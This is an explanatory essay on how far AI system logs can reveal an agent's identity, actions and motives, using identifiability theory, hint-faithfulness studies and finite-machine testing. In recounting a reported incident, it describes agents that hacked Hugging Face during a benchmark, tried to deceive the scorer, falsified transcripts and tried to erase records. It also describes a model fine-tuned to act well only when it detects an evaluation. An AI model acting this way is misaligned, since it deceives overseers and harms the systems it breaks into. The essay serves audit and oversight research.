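# When two agents or histories leave identical records: non-identifiability and what logs can show about an AI

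## Records, identical records and what identifiability means

A quantity is non-identifiable when two different values would produce the same observations, so no amount of data can show which value is true. Statisticians and economists gave the problem its general form around 1950. It arises whenever someone infers a cause from the traces it left, as people now do when they read an AI system's logs to find out what it did, what goals it was pursuing and what it will do next.

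Suppose two delivery robots in an office building go from the post room to the lifts many times a day, always by the north corridor. One takes it because it is shorter and uses less battery. The other takes it because its controller steers it away from cameras, and there is a security camera in the south corridor. The building's log records only the route, and every trip by either robot is entered as "north". Someone who has only this log cannot tell which robot produced it, even with a better analysis or another year of entries.

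A *record* is whatever trace of an agent or process is available to the person drawing the inference, and a *log* is a record that a system writes while it runs. The *record map* assigns to each possible agent or history the record it would leave. Many agents act partly at random, so in general the map gives a probability distribution over records rather than a single record. Two different agents or histories are *record twins* if the map assigns them the same record or the same distribution. "Record twins" is shorthand for agents or histories that are *observationally equivalent*, the established term from statistics and econometrics.

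The standard definitions go back to Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. A structure is a complete account of the hidden variables and how they generate the observed ones, and a model is a set of candidate structures. Two structures are equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. All the candidates that share one distribution form an *equivalence class*. A characteristic of the true structure is *identifiable* if it has the same value in every equivalent structure in the model. Koopmans and Reiersol focus on distributions because even an unlimited sample gives an investigator only the distribution of the observed variables: "Anything not implied in this distribution is not a possible object of statistical inference."

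Two candidates with different distributions may leave the same short log, just as a fair coin and a slightly bent one may both come up heads three times. The coins are not record twins, since more tosses would separate them. Whether two agents are twins also depends on the record map. If the building's log also held the cost that each controller assigned to each corridor, the robots' entries would differ from the first trip onward.

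### Why equal likelihoods cancel

Bayes' rule shows what a log does to the odds between two candidates. For the robots it is:

P(camera-avoider | log) / P(battery-saver | log) = [P(camera-avoider) / P(battery-saver)] × [P(log | camera-avoider) / P(log | battery-saver)]

The first bracket is the *prior odds*, or how much more probable one hypothesis is than the other before anyone looks at the log. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the log is under one hypothesis than under the other. Their product is the *posterior odds*.

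Suppose one robot in five in this building avoids cameras, so the prior odds that a given robot does are 1 to 4. A log of ten "north" entries has probability 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. Ten million entries would also leave the odds unchanged. The same holds if the robots are unpredictable. If both kinds of robot took the north corridor on a random 70 percent of trips, any particular long log would have a tiny probability, but that probability would be the same under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio would still be 1.

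Murjani and Patel (2026) prove this as a theorem on "frozen posterior odds" in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. Their candidates are two models of an environment rather than two agents, but the algebra is the same. The theorem also requires the shared likelihood to be nonzero. If both candidates assign the log zero probability, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined, and the analyst can conclude that both candidates are wrong.

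Only the odds between the twins freeze. Add a third kind of robot, one that picks a corridor by a fair coin toss on each trip, and let the log hold ten entries of "north":

| Candidate | Probability before | Probability of ten "north" entries | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-saver | 40% | 1 | 79.9% |
| Camera-avoider | 10% | 1 | 20.0% |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 1/1024 | 0.1% |

The log doubled the probability of the camera-avoider because it is evidence against coin-tossing. The odds between the camera-avoider and the battery-saver are still 1 to 4. If an analyst truthfully reported that the log made the camera-avoider twice as probable, a reader would probably take that as evidence about cameras, which it is not.

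In *identification*, a dictionary of economics entry, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) discuss the idea that Bayesians escape the problem because a proper prior always yields a proper posterior, whatever the data. Following a 1975 argument by Joseph Kadane, they answer that data can move the posterior away from the prior only for an identifiable parameter. As the table shows, this claim is too strong if it refers to the probability of each single candidate. It is right about the odds between candidates in the same equivalence class, which stay as they were in the prior.

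### Too little data is a different problem

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divides inference into two steps, first from the observations to their probability distribution and then from that distribution to the structure behind it. A shortage of data is a problem in the first step, which more data solves, but non-identifiability arises in the second step and would remain even if the analyst knew the exact distribution.

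Ordinary learning can be slow. Suppose one candidate produces a certain entry with probability 0.50 on each occasion, the other produces it with probability 0.55, and the first is the true one. We can measure the evidence for the first candidate by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in nats. The evidence changes by ln(0.50/0.55), or about −0.095, when the entry appears and by ln(0.50/0.45), or about +0.105, when it does not. Each happens half the time, so the average gain is about 0.005 nats per occasion. An analyst who starts from even odds and wants 20 to 1 needs ln 20, or about 3 nats, which takes about 600 occasions on average.

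Even then, roughly one log in ten of that length would favour the wrong candidate by chance. But after 6,000 entries, the evidence averages 30 nats, which corresponds to odds of about ten trillion to one. For record twins, the gain from every entry is exactly zero.

Some candidates are almost twins. If the second probability is 0.51 instead of 0.55, the analyst needs about 15,000 entries to reach the same 20 to 1, and at 0.501 about 1.5 million. An analyst whose log has a fixed length may be as unable to tell near-twins apart as real twins. But a longer log is worth requesting for near-twins, because enough entries would distinguish them.

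Murjani and Patel point out that when a learner's odds barely move within a single run, a frozen posterior looks just like slow learning. They also simulate the contrast in a small maze with two candidate models, which differ in whether the maze retains a cue from the first step. The difference appears only when the agent runs to the end of the corridor. When the agent always waited, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was exactly zero in all ten repetitions. When it ran half of the time, the logarithm (to base 10) averaged about 301. These figures show that the change can be abrupt, but they come from toy environments with known answers and do not measure how often real logs have the problem.

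A log can be full of relevant-looking entries and still lack the ones needed to tell candidate models apart. In another of their examples, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it. The planner's records contain many shipments on that route, including many late ones, but none sent just after a late one. They therefore cannot show whether lateness persists, which is the belief behind the rule. A single shipment in the period after a late delivery would test it. Finding out whether a log has such a gap requires comparing what the candidate models predict, and exact procedures for this exist for some kinds of model.

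### Identifiability belongs to a question

An analyst who cannot tell which agent left a record can often still answer the question at hand. In a textbook example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Six combinations fit that total, so it does not determine what the person bought. But every combination has fewer than six oranges and an even number of apples, so both facts are certain even though the exact number of apples is unknown. The total number of pieces of fruit is between five and ten. Reporting such a range instead of a single guess within it is called *partial identification*.

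Dufour and Hsiao give a statistical version, in which an observed variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is the difference of two unknown numbers, μ₁ − μ₂. For example, a robot's log might record only the net change in battery charge per shift, where μ₁ is the average amount charged and μ₂ is the average amount used. Data from enough shifts would give precise estimates of the difference and the variance, but infinitely many pairs (μ₁, μ₂) have the same difference. An outside fact, such as a known ratio between the two numbers, would determine both.

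Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, gives a general test for models with finitely many numerical parameters. Under mild conditions, the parameters are locally identifiable, meaning that no other nearby values give the same distribution, exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how sensitive the distribution of the data is to small changes in the parameters. For the battery log, with the variance known to be 1, the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its determinant is 1 − 1 = 0, so it is singular, because raising charging and use by the same amount does not change the distribution of the log. The test is local, so passing it does not rule out distant parameter values that give the same distribution.

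People want to learn an agent's policy, reward function and discount factor from its records. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, given what it has observed so far, such as "always go north" or "go north unless there is a camera there". The *reward function* is a numerical description of what the agent is taken to value at each step, perhaps 1 for each parcel delivered, minus 0.1 for each unit of battery used. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. At 0.9, a parcel ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a parcel now. A log of actions gives direct evidence only about the policy, and only in the situations that arose. It gives indirect evidence about the reward function and discount factor, through the policy, and many reward functions lead to the same policy.

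The two robots differ in motive, but nearly everything a building manager needs to know is the same for both. They will take the same route tomorrow if the corridors don't change, and arrive at the same time if they drive at the same speed. The manager can therefore ignore the ambiguity when planning the parcel round, but not when about to move the camera.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the same definitions to safety tests of language models. What Santos-Grueiro calls an indistinguishability set is a set of hypotheses about a model's values that all give the same distribution over everything an evaluator can observe. Good behaviour in the test shows only that the model belongs to the set. Each set is specific to one test, and two members of it may act differently outside that test. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model,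 Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to diverge when the same intent came without them. This shows that such a model is possible, but not how common they are. Testing is still useful because it can expose violations and bound behaviour within the range of the test.

Any question can be made identifiable by ruling out every candidate but one that would leave the same record. If we assume that no robot in the building reacts to cameras, then "north" proves a concern for battery. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against ruling out candidates just to get an answer. In their view, prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly simplicity, should decide what goes into the model. When a report claims to have read an agent's motive from its log, the first thing to check is which other motives its authors allowed for.

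### Underdetermination in philosophy

Philosophers of science call a wider version of this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century, pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of them to give up. W. V. O. Quine later extended the idea from physics to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the claim that rival theories may fit the same evidence equally well, which is closer to the problem of record twins. Philosophers dispute whether every theory has such rivals. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that instruments and background assumptions change, so anyone who calls two theories empirically equivalent must show it case by case. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine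 Theory?*, grants that isolated cases occur but regards the claim that every theory has such rivals as little more than speculation.

A proof of observational equivalence does not depend on how that dispute is settled, because it concerns only a stated class of candidates and a stated record map. If the real robot is of a kind left out of that class, the proof does not cover it. Norton also suspects that two theories whose equivalence is easy to demonstrate may be one theory in two wordings. This suspicion does not apply to the two robots, because moving the camera to the north corridor would change the camera-avoider's route but not the battery-saver's. If two descriptions of a controller agreed for every camera placement and every level of charge, it would be less clear that they described different controllers, and for most purposes there would be nothing left to find out.

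## Checking what an AI's log contains and whether it can be trusted

An investigator who receives an AI system's log should first write down what they want to learn from it. Most investigations concern four questions: which system acted, what it did, why it did it, and what it would do in other circumstances. The recorded model version helps answer the first question. To answer the second, the investigator needs the tool calls and their results. Tool calls are requests by which a language model acts on something outside itself, such as by running a command or searching a database. To learn why the system acted, the investigator needs whatever the model had read beforehand and any reasoning it wrote out. The log contains no direct evidence of what the system would do in other circumstances, because those circumstances did not arise.

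The investigator should then list what the log leaves out, because two agents that a fuller log would distinguish can leave identical records in this one. Suppose a company's AI agent deleted a folder of old customer files, and the company wants to know how it happened. Each row of this table describes two agents whose records would be identical if the log lacked one kind of entry and the remaining entries matched.

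| Missing from the log | One agent | Its twin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Deleted the folder on a manager's instruction | Deleted the folder unasked |
| Tool calls | Looked for a backup copy, then reported that one existed | Reported a backup copy without looking |
| Tool results | Saw "backup complete" and went ahead | Saw "backup failed" and went ahead |
| Reasoning text | Wanted to free disk space | Wanted to hide a mistake it had made in the files |
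| Model version | Was the model that the company had tested | Was an older model that the provider ran in its place |
| Memory | Relied on a saved note from an earlier session listing the folder as junk | Decided for itself that the folder was junk |
| Time of each action | Deleted the folder before the legal department asked to keep it | Deleted the folder after that request |

Adding the missing entry distinguishes the two agents or histories only if the entry is accurate. That is a modest assumption for a timestamp the operating system recorded, but a much bigger one for the agent's account of its own reasons.

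### Two runs with the same tool calls

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an AI agent that receives a support ticket about clients that cannot connect to a database running on three machines. At its second step, the agent checks the listener, the program on each machine that accepts incoming connections, and finds that none is running on the third machine. In run A, the agent makes this check because it plans to go through every layer of the infrastructure from the top down. In run B, it makes the check because it noticed "TNS", which marks Oracle network errors, in the error message. The tool calls and the saved state at that step are identical in both runs.

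If clients on the next ticket failed to connect but the error message lacked those letters, the agent with the checklist would still check the listener, while the other might never look at it. A support team that saw only run B's tool calls and assumed the agent was following a checklist would overestimate how thorough the agent is.

Whether the two runs are record twins depends on what else the team has. Vispute and Kadam assume that it has the full text of every response the model wrote, which may well include the reason for the check. They argue against relying on that text because the model may not state its reason, may state one that it made up afterwards, and varies its wording so much from run to run that an analyst can hardly compare reasons across thousands of investigations. Only the first two problems concern identifiability. The third is an inconvenience that a better way of reading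 the text could reduce. Vispute and Kadam call their argument one of "non-identifiability", but their claim is weaker than observational equivalence as Koopmans and Reiersol defined it. They accept that recovering the reasons is logically possible and deny only that anyone can, in general, recover them faithfully in a standard form.

Vispute and Kadam's remedy is to have the agent record its intention, observation and inference in separate fields at each step. This helps because a reason the agent wrote before seeing a result cannot have been fitted to that result. But the fields still contain the agent's own account, as they acknowledge. An agent that reacts to error messages, but whose training rewarded orderly explanations, might write "checking each layer in turn" every time. Even the fuller log would then not distinguish it from an agent that follows a checklist.

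The investigator can verify some of what an agent reports. In a deployment that Vispute and Kadam describe, an agent reported searching the Montreal region, but the request it had sent named Ashburn. They propose that software outside the agent's control copy every tool call and its result to storage the agent cannot write to. After the session, another program compares the copies with the agent's account and scores how well they match from 0 to 1. It also counts the calls the agent left out and the ones it invented. The comparison can establish what the agent did, but it can test the agent's stated reason only when that reason implies a particular action, as in the Montreal case. Vispute and Kadam have so far published the design and some preliminary figures, and are still validating the design on varied workloads.

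### Which model answered

The model name in a log may be wrong too. Many companies use a language model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a provider and get text back. Their logs record the name of the model they asked for, but the provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, such as one from the same family with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the auditor's problem as determining whether the outputs come from the advertised model's distribution, P_spec(y|x), which gives the probability of each possible output y for a prompt x.

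If the provider sends a fraction ρ of the requests to the substitute, chosen at random, the outputs follow a mixture:

P_actual(y|x) = (1 − ρ) × P_spec(y|x) + ρ × P_alt(y|x)

If the two models differ on some prompt the auditor sends, this mixture differs from the advertised distribution, so an honest provider and a cheating one are not record twins. The gap is only ρ times the gap between the models, so the two providers are near-twins when ρ is small. If honest providers all served a model in exactly the same way, an auditor could still detect the cheating by collecting enough answers.

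But honest providers differ in how they run the same model, which *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies as the central obstacle. They may change the temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is), exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt. Suppose that, at temperature 1, the advertised model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no prompt 80 percent of the time, and the substitute does so 30 percent of the time. A provider that uses the substitute for a tenth of requests will return "yes" in 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75 percent of cases. An honest provider that sets the temperature to about 1.26 will also return "yes" in 75 percent of cases, because a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, and 4 to the power 1/1.26 is about 3. The answers to this prompt therefore cannot distinguish the two providers.

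Longer answers give the auditor more evidence. The method in *API-TAIL* scores each response by how many standard deviations more surprising it is under the claimed model than a typical sample at the same temperature. Legitimate changes of settings shift the scores of the whole batch together. A substitute model produces individual responses that stay atypical at every temperature, so the auditor looks for a tail of outliers. With 200 requests and a substitution rate of 10 percent, about 20 responses would come from the substitute, so the auditor very likely has some of them, and the difficulty is recognising them. The method also requires the claimed model's probabilities, which an auditor can compute from a trusted copy of the model but not from the returned text alone.

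An investigator who has only an old log is worse off because they cannot choose new prompts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes this as the usual situation of outside auditors, who work after the fact and do not control prompts, sampling or internal logging. According to the paper, methods that use only output behaviour or style are often not very robust to realistic substitution. Outputs can therefore support a suspicion about a large batch of answers, but they are poor evidence of which model wrote a particular one. A record from the server that ran the model is better evidence, if the investigator trusts the server's operator.

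### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of success. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken in to obtain test solutions. The Bloomberg reporters Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, also wrote that the agents were looking for test answers.

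A later investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded instead that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI invited in the three researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they spent six days on its premises. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning that each agent wrote as it worked. Roughly 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

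The break-in alone is compatible with either motive, because an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would both search Hugging Face for private datasets and transcripts of earlier runs. The message board and the transcripts provide more evidence. They show that within hours of setting up the board, and about two days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags themselves, so they did not need to steal them. They also show that the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Many had concluded that their own task could not be solved in the intended way, so information about the scorer was more useful to them than a list of answers.

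The agents' belief about the scorer was false. OpenAI ran no such check, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had computed. An investigator who knew the real scoring rule but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why agents that could already pass kept looking for ways to cheat. The messages and reasoning text revealed the false belief behind this behavior.

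Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could receive several labels:

| Motive that the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
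| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Of the 100 agents, 97 expressed one of the top two motives and 89 expressed the other, so at least 86 expressed both. When the AI system had to choose one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's transcript for reasons other than copying its solution.

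The labels are good evidence that most of these agents had mixed motives. The 60 to 30 split is much less certain, because the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail and agents that joined in one hour are not a random sample of the 700. The agents already had the flags, which is some independent evidence for the ranking.

How much the ranking matters depends on its use. In its August technical report, OpenAI described the agents as pursuing the goal of solving their evaluation tasks. The record supports this description well, and it covers both motives. It is enough for someone asking whether the attack grew out of the test, but not for someone trying to prevent a repeat, because better protection for the answer keys would do little about agents that wanted to deceive the scorer.

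### Gaps, falsified entries and unreliable analysts

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators and OpenAI traced samples of messages back to the agents that had written them and found that these transcripts held only about 30 percent of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied a broader set, selected with a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable source of six more. They estimate that the final data include a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

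From the extra data, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, was the name of an agent that had coordinated the work of many others. They had previously taken it for a stage of some large project. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They needed these estimates to work out whether an agent had invented a technique or picked it up from another.

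A dataset with 90 percent of the activity is enough to support claims about what most agents did. It is weaker evidence that something never happened, particularly here, because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased some of the missing passages, and some agents had tried to trigger resets in order to erase passages. An agent that succeeded could leave the same transcript as one that never wrote the passage. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempt and, given the agents' many failures, doubt that there was one during the period they studied.

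The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the reasoning around them was about deceiving the automated scorer. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed several cases the investigators knew of from other evidence. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out. They doubt there was large-scale tampering mainly because they would have expected to see intermediate attempts as well. They also searched for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning text and found no evidence of it, which matters because the motive labels depend on that text.

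Most transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent gave a harmless-looking description to a malicious change it submitted to a private Hugging Face repository, and the AI analyst did not say explicitly that this was deceptive.

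Credulous analysts are a particular problem for a study of motives, because they may just repeat the reasons the agents gave. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but wrote, "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI analysts this time, but thinks this will probably change.

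OpenAI also limited what the investigators could ask. The seven questions in their agreement covered the agents' actions, reasoning and attempts at concealment, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack, although METR had called for that kind of access after such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

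### How far reasoning text can separate motives

The motive labels are only as reliable as the reasoning text they are based on. Researchers call such text *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and they often test this by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the model answers a four-option multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers count the hint as an influence and check whether the reasoning text acknowledges it. They collected 10,276 such cases and had two independent systems classify the texts.

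The published rates vary widely. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude's developer, that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and found faithfulness rates as low as 25 percent for some kinds of hint. The 2026 paper also reports a keyword search of text from open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 87.5 percent of cases, these models acknowledged the hint in the reasoning they wrote before answering, but they acknowledged it in the answer in only 28.6 percent. If both figures cover the same cases, then in at least 58.9 percent of them the acknowledgement appeared only in the reasoning, and a log of final answers alone would omit it.

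The models, hints and measures behind the 25 and 87.5 percent figures all differ, so the gap does not show that newer models are more honest. A keyword search also counts texts in which the model mentions a hint and rejects it.

Using the lower figure, suppose a model that follows a hint mentions it in its reasoning text 25 percent of the time, and a model that ignores the hint mentions it 1 percent of the time. A mention is then strong evidence that the model followed the hint. Its likelihood ratio is 25, which raises the probability that the model followed the hint from 50 to 96 percent. If the text doesn't mention the hint, the ratio is 0.75/0.99, or about 0.76, which is very weak evidence that the model ignored it and lowers the probability only from 50 to 43 percent. But if models that ignore a hint still mention it 20 percent of the time, perhaps to reject it, even a mention has a ratio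 of only 1.25.

This asymmetry helps in interpreting the Hugging Face transcripts. The agents wrote openly about cheating and attacking systems they knew were out of bounds, and it is hard to see why an agent would invent such plans to make a good impression. Their statements are therefore fairly good evidence that they meant to deceive the scorer. The statements are weaker evidence that the agents had no other, unwritten motive, and they do not show how much each stated motive contributed.

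Researchers running hint experiments can compare a model's answers with and without the hint, a comparison that incident investigators lack. But the answer can also change by chance. If a model picked among four options at random both times, and the researchers had fixed the hinted option in advance, its answer would switch to that option on 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19 percent, of questions. A rule that attributes every such switch to the hint would count these as influence, and would count the reasoning text as unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had no effect. Repeating the run without the hint would show how often the answer changes by chance.

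Reasoning text may also come too late to explain a decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* recounts 2026 research on models' internal activations that found cases in which a model had settled on its answer early and kept producing reasoning anyway. An investigator who read such a text as a record of deliberation would give weight to steps that played no part in the choice.

### Tamper-evident logs

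Investigators can at least find out whether someone changed a log after its entries were written. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. The logging software computes a fingerprint for each entry together with the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry 40 = H(fingerprint of entry 39, text of entry 40)

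When a log's fingerprints are chained, changing entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party. An investigator can then recompute the chain and compare the result with the deposited copy. Entries added since the last deposit remain unprotected, because someone could alter or delete them without causing a mismatch.

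The chain protects an entry only after the software adds it. An entry that was false when it was added will pass every later check, and an event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain, so a company also needs something like the independent copies of tool calls that Vispute and Kadam propose.

Digital signatures address doubts about who wrote an entry. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident began signing their messages after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A valid signature showed that a message came from the holder of a particular key, but nobody had verified which agent held that key. In one case, an agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

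None of these protections helps establish a robot's motive. A fingerprint depends only on the log entries, so the battery-saving robot and the camera-avoiding one would end the year with the same final fingerprint.

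## Testing whether two candidate agents can be told apart

If an investigator has two explanations of a trustworthy log, whether any log of that kind could distinguish them is a mathematical question. The mathematician Edward Moore gave early answers in 1956 in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* ("Gedanken-experiments" means thought experiments). Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. A state is everything a machine carries over from its past that can affect what it does next. At each step, the machine receives an input, gives an output and moves to a state that depends on the input and its present state. An experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but cannot look inside.

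Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same outputs, even though a further experiment would distinguish the two. This holds even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine and tries different inputs on each.

If the experiment lasts 1,000 steps, a second machine could count its own steps, copy the first machine through step 1,000, and give a different output at step 1,001. The experiment would end before the difference appeared. In the office building, a robot that takes the north corridor a thousand times and then switches to the south corridor would pass any test of a thousand trips. The theorem proves only that such a robot could exist. Its probability depends on the investigator's prior odds.

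The imitator needs memory to count and may need about a thousand times as many states as the machine it copies, so a limit on the number of states can rule it out. Moore showed that if two machines have at most n states each and any experiment can distinguish them, then some experiment of at most 2n − 1 steps can.

The proof groups the states of both machines, at most 2n in total, by whether they give the same outputs for every input sequence of length 1, then length 2, and so on. Increasing the length can split groups but never merge them. If going from length k to length k + 1 splits nothing, no greater length will either. Two states agree for k + 2 steps exactly when, for every first input, they give the same output and move to states that agree for k + 1 steps. Since agreeing for k + 1 steps is the same as agreeing for k, any two states that agree for k + 1 steps also agree for k + 2.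 If any states can be told apart, length 1 gives at least two groups, and each further length adds at least one until the splitting stops. There cannot be more groups than states, so it stops by length 2n − 1.

An experimenter who knows the limit can therefore finish testing. For a robot with at most five states and two possible inputs, they would run all 512 input sequences of length nine, resetting the robot before each one. If two such robots give the same outputs in all 512 tests, they will give the same outputs for any other input sequence. Moore also showed that one long experiment can replace the resets if the experimenter knows the exact number of states, the machine can get from every state to every other, and no two states behave alike.

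This bound has little practical use for large machines. A controller with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 states, and the number of input sequences to try has more than 630,000 digits. A language-model agent has far more than 20 bits of working memory. But an investigator who has written down two candidates has an easier task, because they only need to find a situation in which those two would act differently.

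### Inputs that occurred and inputs that could occur

Moore's experimenter chooses the inputs, but someone with an old log has only the inputs the system happened to receive. Murjani and Patel, who proved the theorem on frozen posterior odds, therefore define two kinds of equivalence. Two candidates are *globally equivalent* if they give every possible history the same probability. They are *equivalent relative to a policy* if they give the same probability to every history the policy can produce. The battery-saver and the camera-avoider are equivalent relative to a building whose only camera is in the south corridor, but they are not globally equivalent.

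A longer log would help tell two agents apart unless they are equivalent relative to the log's circumstances, which include what could have happened as well as what did. The building's owners might, for example, move the camera to the north corridor on one randomly chosen day each year. A week's log would probably contain no such day, but the two robots would not be record twins, and a few more years of entries would distinguish them.

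### Two models of the same maze

The small maze in Murjani and Patel's simulation is a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right branch, and the two candidates are models of it. At each step, the agent either waits or runs to the end of the corridor, and then sees "left" or "right". In both models, the first observation is a fair coin toss, and so is any observation after waiting. If the agent runs later, it sees the same side as in the first observation under the "cue" model, but gets a new coin toss under the "blind" model.

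The cue model has three states: the start, one in which it retains "left" and one in which it retains "right". The blind model has one state. If the agent always waits, both models give any sequence of k observations a probability of 1/2^k, so the agent's records cannot distinguish them. But if the agent waits once, sees "left", then runs and sees "right", that history has probability 0 under the cue model and 1/4 under the blind model.

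An agent can visit every state of the true maze without learning which model is correct. The agent that always waits visits every state of the cue model, spending half of its trials in the state that retains "left" and half in the one that retains "right". It can't tell the models apart because they differ only in what happens when the agent runs from one of those states, and it never runs. If the agent could see which state the maze was in, trying every action in every state would be enough to learn the model. In the T-maze the state is hidden, so the records need to contain an action taken after a history for which the models predict different outcomes.

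### Searching pairs of states

The procedure that Murjani and Patel propose takes two fully specified models and the set of actions that the agent might take. It follows both models through the same histories and keeps track of the pair of states they would be in. Computer scientists call the structure made up of these pairs the *product automaton*. The search works as follows:

1. Put the pair of starting states in a queue.
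2. Take the next pair from the queue. For each action the agent might take, compare the probabilities that the two models give to the next observation. If they differ, stop and report the pair and the action.
3. If they agree for every action, add to the queue every new pair that a possible action and observation would lead to.
4. Repeat from step 2. If the queue runs out, report that the models are equivalent relative to the policy.

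The T-maze has only three pairs to check:

| Cue model's state | Chance of "left" after waiting | Chance of "left" after running |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 in both models | 1/2 in both models |
| Retains "left" | 1/2 in both models | 1 in the cue model, 1/2 in the blind model |
| Retains "right" | 1/2 in both models | 0 in the cue model, 1/2 in the blind model |

If the agent always waits, the search compares the models only on the waiting column, finds no difference and returns that they are equivalent. If the agent may also run, the search stops at the second row and returns a test that separates the models, which is to run in the state that retains "left". Murjani and Patel call this the missing experiment. The search checks the pairs closest to the start first, so no shorter experiment would separate the models.

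The method works because a history's probability is the product of the probabilities of its observations. If the models agree at every pair the agent can reach, the factors are equal, so the products are too. If they disagree at a reachable pair, the shortest possible history leading to a disagreement has the same nonzero probability under both models. The next observation can then have different probabilities under the two models, which gives the extended history different probabilities as well.

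Comparing the probabilities of whole histories would be less convenient because unequal factors can have equal products (1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 × 1), and in general no finite machine can keep track of all such coincidences. The number of histories also grows exponentially with their length. The search, however, took 4.65 seconds to cover all 1,001,000 pairs of states from two models, one with 1,000 states and the other with 1,001.

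Murjani and Patel also compared whole histories to check their program. They used 2,500 random pairs of models and 1,200 pairs constructed to be equivalent relative to the policy. The two methods gave the same result on all 3,700 pairs. The comparison covered only histories up to a fixed length, so only the proof shows that the method is correct for longer ones.

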